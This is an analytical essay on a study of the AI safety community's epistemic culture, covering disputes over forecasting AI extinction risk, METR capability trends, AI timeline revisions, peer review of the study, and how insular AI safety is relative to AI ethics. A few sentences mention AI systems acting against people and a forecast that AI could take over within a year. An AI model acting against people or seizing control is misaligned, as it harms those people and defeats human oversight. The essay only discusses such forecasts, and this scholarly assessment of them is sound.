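Judging a forecaster takes many questions. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance to each of ten events and eight of them happen. The eight hits score 0.04 each and the two misses 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. The same person would have averaged 0.20 by claiming certainty every time and 0.25 by always saying 50 percent. The score rewards people for stating the probability they believe.

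A forecast that AI will pass a particular test by a particular date can be scored this way, but a forecast of human extinction can't, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and another gives 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, the second person gets the better score, even if the true risk was 10 percent.

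### The argument that the probabilities are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they object to governments relying on probabilities of extinction. They consider three ways to justify such a probability to a skeptic and argue that each fails.

A forecaster can estimate an event's probability from similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. But no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligent AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, and we can't infer from either whether anyone will build such a system or be able to control it.

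A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

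Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, and a second one, G, who is just as good except that G never gives a probability below 1 percent. Their forecasts differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is lower than that, and then by less than a percentage point. They calculate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for us to be 95 percent sure that F would get the better Brier score.

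That number depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every event also had a true probability below 1 percent. Hardly anyone has a record like that today, but a tournament could build one. The lack of similar past events is a more serious problem. Someone who was excellent at forecasting 800 rare events in finance and politics might still have no idea about superintelligence.

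Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high.

The size of the estimated risk matters because governments might act on it. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures. A 0.01 percent risk amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

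### Replies from a forecaster and a safety researcher

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote her reply and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that everyone makes forecasts about AI anyway. Someone who calls the risk "very unlikely" has also made an estimate, but one that others can't examine. She thinks changes in a forecast are often more informative than the number itself, as with the forecasts on Ukraine.

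In one of Hickman's examples, a skeptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The skeptic also gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's estimate. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said "negligible".

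The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make such reasoning more systematic. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk which earlier events would be most informative about the eventual outcome. Forecasts of those events can be scored within a few years. This method shows which observations ought to change an estimated probability of extinction, though it doesn't make that probability testable.

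Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, was more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, although she strongly disagrees with them about the danger. She compares science to a court, which throws out some good evidence because its rules have to work for biased people. She thinks loosening the rules about what counts as evidence for policy would sooner produce vaccine bans than sensible AI regulation. But cautious rules are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. His argument was speculative too, a word Cotra says should not mean "obviously wrong and dismissible".

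She also gives a good example of how AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down slightly. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment's design stopped working, because some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on for fear of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

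Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants restrictions. In aviation it falls on the manufacturer, with a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites this standard as a model for the attitude safety research should take, though not as a number to copy. An AI company could not meet such a standard today, for the same reasons that no one can estimate the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make a convincing case that officials should not treat 3 percent or 0.38 percent as a measurement. But that case doesn't show that the risk is small, nor does it support their claim that restrictions are "likely to increase" it, which is also a forecast and has no number attached.

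### The record to December 2026

Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that many fears about AI were "speculative". She wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say after that time had passed, and whether there would be "some new excuse for why this didn't all shake out". Those deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029 and have not yet passed.

AI has progressed very fast since then. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR measures this progress with what it calls a time horizon. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

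Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. In his reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation he tried, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

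Progress is less impressive on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. Extrapolations from METR's chart put the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A gap isn't surprising, because everyday work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, but one this large is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

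The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed dated forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

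The group then moved its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered a more demanding milestone, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. The most bullish of its forecasters had previously given this a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

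They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could not discuss. Still, neither referees nor LessWrong commenters can check the evidence that most influenced these forecasts.

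Changing a forecast is not an excuse in Ahmed's sense, as long as the old one stays on the record and someone eventually scores it. But the new milestone will be hard to score because it depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about milestones with unclear outcomes, citing a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence that turned out to depend on exam results.

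In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result supports his earlier position, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

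These results are about what AI can do. Forecasts of catastrophe also assume, for instance, that capable systems will act against people and that nobody will manage to stop them. Ahmed's "speculative" still applies to those assumptions, but it no longer describes the expectation that AI would improve very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to twelve months. A year without a takeover won't show whether he overstated the risk.

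The forecasting record on AI capabilities weakens one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They wrote that anyone who gives weight to estimates of extinction risk should prefer the superforecasters' figures to those of AI experts, because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. Todd found the opposite, at least on AI progress. His finding removes much of the reason for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38 percent over the experts' 3 percent, though it doesn't show that the experts' figure is closer to the truth.

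## From preprint to First Monday, and the response since

Ahmed presented the study at Princeton on September 19, 2023, seven months before it came out. The organizers described it as research in progress in the seminar notice, Princeton CITP's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Only members of the university could attend, and nobody recorded the talk. The abstract in the notice is almost word for word the published one. It already claims that several communities have merged into one, and it lists the same four sources of evidence. The central claim did not change before publication, though other parts of the paper may have.

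In November 2023 the five authors posted a preprint titled "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety" on SSRN, an online repository for research papers. By April they had changed "epistemic community" in the title to "epistemic culture", the phrase from the seminar. "Culture" is the safer word because habits and institutions are easier to observe on forums and in prize announcements than shared values are. The authors still argue for a single community, so the new title changed the emphasis more than the argument.

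The old title still appears in other people's references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the work three times, as a preprint, a forthcoming article and a published article.

### Reviewed by the other contributors

First Monday published the special issue on April 14, 2024. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society edited it. Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher, including one of her own, which a conference had rejected with some useful reviews. She asked around for similar work, found a journal willing to publish it together, and had the authors review one another's papers.

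Metcalf said they had also asked the authors for the earlier reviews of their papers and "thought really hard" about how to make the process supportive. He saw a pattern of reviewers complaining that a paper seemed negative about the computing community or generalized too much about people. Metcalf thought these complaints were wrong because the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence. He thought even interdisciplinary computing venues pressured authors not to criticize the community too much.

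The special issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf, give a more sweeping explanation in *Introduction for the special issue* (2024). They argue that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Rejected papers are weak evidence for this, because conferences also reject many uncritical papers and accept some very critical ones. For example, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a famous critique of large language models, appeared at a computing conference in 2021.

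The arrangement is also awkward for this study because Ahmed has pointed out that safety researchers build on one another's work without peer review, and the study's own reviewers had answered a call for papers about power. They can catch a bad citation or a muddled argument, and they probably know more sociology than the average machine learning referee, but they are less likely to question the premise.

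Unlike most forum posts, at least some of the papers in the issue had already faced unfriendly reviewers, and an editor still had to accept them. But Metcalf set aside the complaint about generalizing, which is the one a safety researcher would most likely have raised against a paper that describes several groups as one community. He was speaking of the papers as a whole and did not say which of them had drawn that complaint. A referee from the safety field, even an unfriendly one, would have been worth having.

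Other papers in the issue have affected how people describe the study. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres contributed one on "TESCREAL", their acronym for a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they hold responsible for the race to build AGI. Metcalf told Hendrix that the study documents "a strong recruitment effort from the TESCREALists", whose money pulls scientists into one ideology and obscures other paths. He added that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. His description of a recruitment effort is a claim about what the funders intend, which goes well beyond the study's stated aim of describing a community. Torres was more careful on one point, conceding that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or don't know how close they are to them.

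### Few direct replies

Detailed critiques of the study are hard to find. Most writers who mention it borrow a definition or a single observation, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with forecasting. Its widest influence may have been indirect. Ahmed told Overthink that the work partly inspired *Washington Post* reporting on university AI safety groups.

Someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, which led to a short exchange about readability. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not work out the main point. That is a little unfair, since the abstract states the main claim in its third sentence. But the reader also wanted to know what new information the paper offered, and people on LessWrong already know that their field has forums and essay prizes. Evidence that recruitment and research reinforce each other would be new to them, but an introduction can only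 state that claim.

### Is the field insular?

Five weeks after the study was published, the law professor Kevin Frazier quoted its sentence about members of the community being spread across the tech industry, academia and policy organizations in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024). The study uses this spread to explain the community's influence. Frazier instead thinks that the variety of professions protects the community from "being easily dismissed as an insular and exclusive bunch". He also points to its international membership, and to members who build AI for a living and would lose money if governments restricted it.

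Frazier finds this variety partly because he draws the community's boundary broadly. He says the community cannot be defined precisely and that people belong to it because they share concerns. His examples include journalists, biologists, and students working with the philosopher Luciano Floridi at Yale, some of whom may never have called themselves part of AI safety. Almost any group would look open if it included everyone who shared its concerns. The study is about people who also share ways of producing knowledge, and a biologist worried about AI may share none of them.

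Celia Ford's article on insularity in Transformer does not cite the study but makes a similar case, with more detail about personal ties. Researchers, company staff and funders in the San Francisco Bay Area are often one another's friends, colleagues or partners. A founder and several researchers at METR came from AI companies, and it has also hired people from 80,000 Hours and from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Ford found that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith, but she worries that a few ideas can dominate when everyone works in the same few buildings. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so money from within the field supported this criticism of it.

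One reader of Transformer thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, noting that BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn to reach people outside the old circles. Another, who wanted a more balanced article, wrote that most MATS participants publish at a major conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute could fund only half of the projects it wanted to through a £15 million grant program. This reader also cited the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists, as a sign of outreach. Frazier was a Tarbell fellow when he wrote his article, so he is closer to the subject than his job suggests.

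The most useful evidence comes from people in the field. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. He asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent this, and what mistakes the field had made. Eight said the field was too insular. Some of them regretted that it dismissed AI ethics or was distant from universities, and others that it neglected social science and used off-putting jargon. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way.

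Four of the 17 thought there was too little independent thinking. Ole Jorgensen said many people were probably "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Since McLean asked an open question about mistakes, eight out of 17 is a lot. The other nine did not necessarily disagree, because he counted only people who brought a subject up.

McLean conducted these interviews in the year or so before the study came out, so they are good evidence about the field it described. They support the study's picture of a close-knit community more strongly than Frazier's article undermines it. Recruitment has probably widened since then, but a field that recruits widely can still depend on a small circle for money and approval.

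### The distance from AI ethics

A Transformer reader asked how the field compares with academia, and doubted that academia would do better. The study has no comparison group, but the network analysis in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* provides one, at least for AI ethics.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, using a language model to remove papers that did not belong. They then examined co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of all collaborations, 83.1 percent stayed within one camp. Their figures imply that only about half would have if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

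Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. Safety is the larger group in this data, which raises its percentage, so the two fields look about equally insular, and criticism of AI safety for being insular probably applies to AI ethics too.

These three percentages fit a calculation with only two camps, but by the paper's own keyword count, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. The result therefore depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller assigned those people, or whether they left them out.

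They also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths from safety to ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few people who have many co-authors and has little to do with safety or ethics. A better sign of separation is that 16.9 percent of pairs of researchers, one from each field, can reach each other through at most five steps of co-authorship, compared with an expected 21.5 percent.

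Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. For ethics, they collected 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and gathered another 1,397 from the output of selected organizations and researchers. This supports the Princeton study's account of a field that developed with its own publishing channels.

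One of the two researchers then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it discussed and the remedies it proposed. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in designing a system, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which nobody in the ethics collection did. Both groups want explanations of AI decisions, but ethics researchers want them so that they can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

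But the two fields overlap heavily. Both worry about opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, and both try to work out what people value and build it into AI systems. Their abstracts have also grown more alike in language over the years, mostly because the wording of safety papers has moved toward that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making scientific prose more uniform.

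The two analyses are compatible, since people can work on the same problem for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That fits the Princeton study, which explains the field through recruitment, funding and habit as much as through ideas. However, both analyses leave out blog posts, and Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints, so neither covers researchers who publish only on the Alignment Forum.

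### One community or several?

A clear boundary with AI ethics would not make AI safety a single community, because the field could still be divided internally. The study's definition requires shared values and methods, and the interviews are the best test of both.

McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. These are some of his counts:

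| Question | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble the language models of 2023? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing route to catastrophe? | 7 yes, to some degree | 2 no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Should people campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 yes | 3 no |

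Most of these disagreements are about the future, and a community can survive many of those, as physicists did when they argued for decades about what their next collider would find. A bigger problem for the study is that nine of the 17 thought the field relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That is a disagreement about what should count as evidence, which members of an epistemic community are supposed to agree on.

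A reasonable reply on the study's behalf is that the community changed its methods together, as a community might. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who now favors experiments, defended the older theoretical work by arguing that no one then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. People who complained about abstract research were mostly complaining about the past, and they were happier with the amount of experimental work in 2023.

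McLean's sample can't settle the matter. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which exaggerates the divisions. But he could not get anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization and the target of much of the criticism, so one important side is missing. Everyone he approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so their agreement on that point is a result of whom he invited and isn't evidence about the field.

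Ahmed herself has qualified the claim of unity. She told Overthink that not all her interviewees identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, and that people who joined later had different reasons from the first wave. She also described the community as "very divided" on regulation, and said that one group, which has little funding, wants to stop development until proper safeguards exist.

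She recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes a "public" effective altruism, concerned with causes like animal welfare, from a "core" with more contentious ideas about AI and the far future. If Gleiberman is right, the study's definition might fit the core quite well but the wider membership badly. A claim about the core alone would be more modest than the one in the abstract, and probably easier to defend.

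Another possibility is that the word "safety" makes the field look more united than it is. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) cites the study for its account of the people who understand safety in terms of existential risk, and argues that safety is a "boundary object", something that lets different groups work together without agreeing on what it means. A model could satisfy one of the two policies Wang compares and fail the other: the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, and SB 1047, a California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses.

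Wang's argument is compatible with treating the study's community as one of several groups that use the word, but it makes it harder to tell from a job title or a paper's keywords who belongs to that community. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected support this. They most often discuss risks from badly specified systems, such as a poor choice of model, overfitting to one dataset, or a faulty benchmark, and many of their authors would fit in any machine learning department. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against the idea that everyone in AI safety is committed to strong longtermism, which they say persists because some researchers avoid discussing the tensions between the fields.

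Roytburg and Miller have released their data and code, so someone could test the study's claim more directly. They could remove the ethics papers, see whether the remaining authors form one cluster or several, and identify those who post on the Alignment Forum or have received grants from effective altruist funders. If the study is right, these people should be tightly connected even when they work on different subjects. If they are instead divided by topic and employer like the other authors, "community" is too strong a word.
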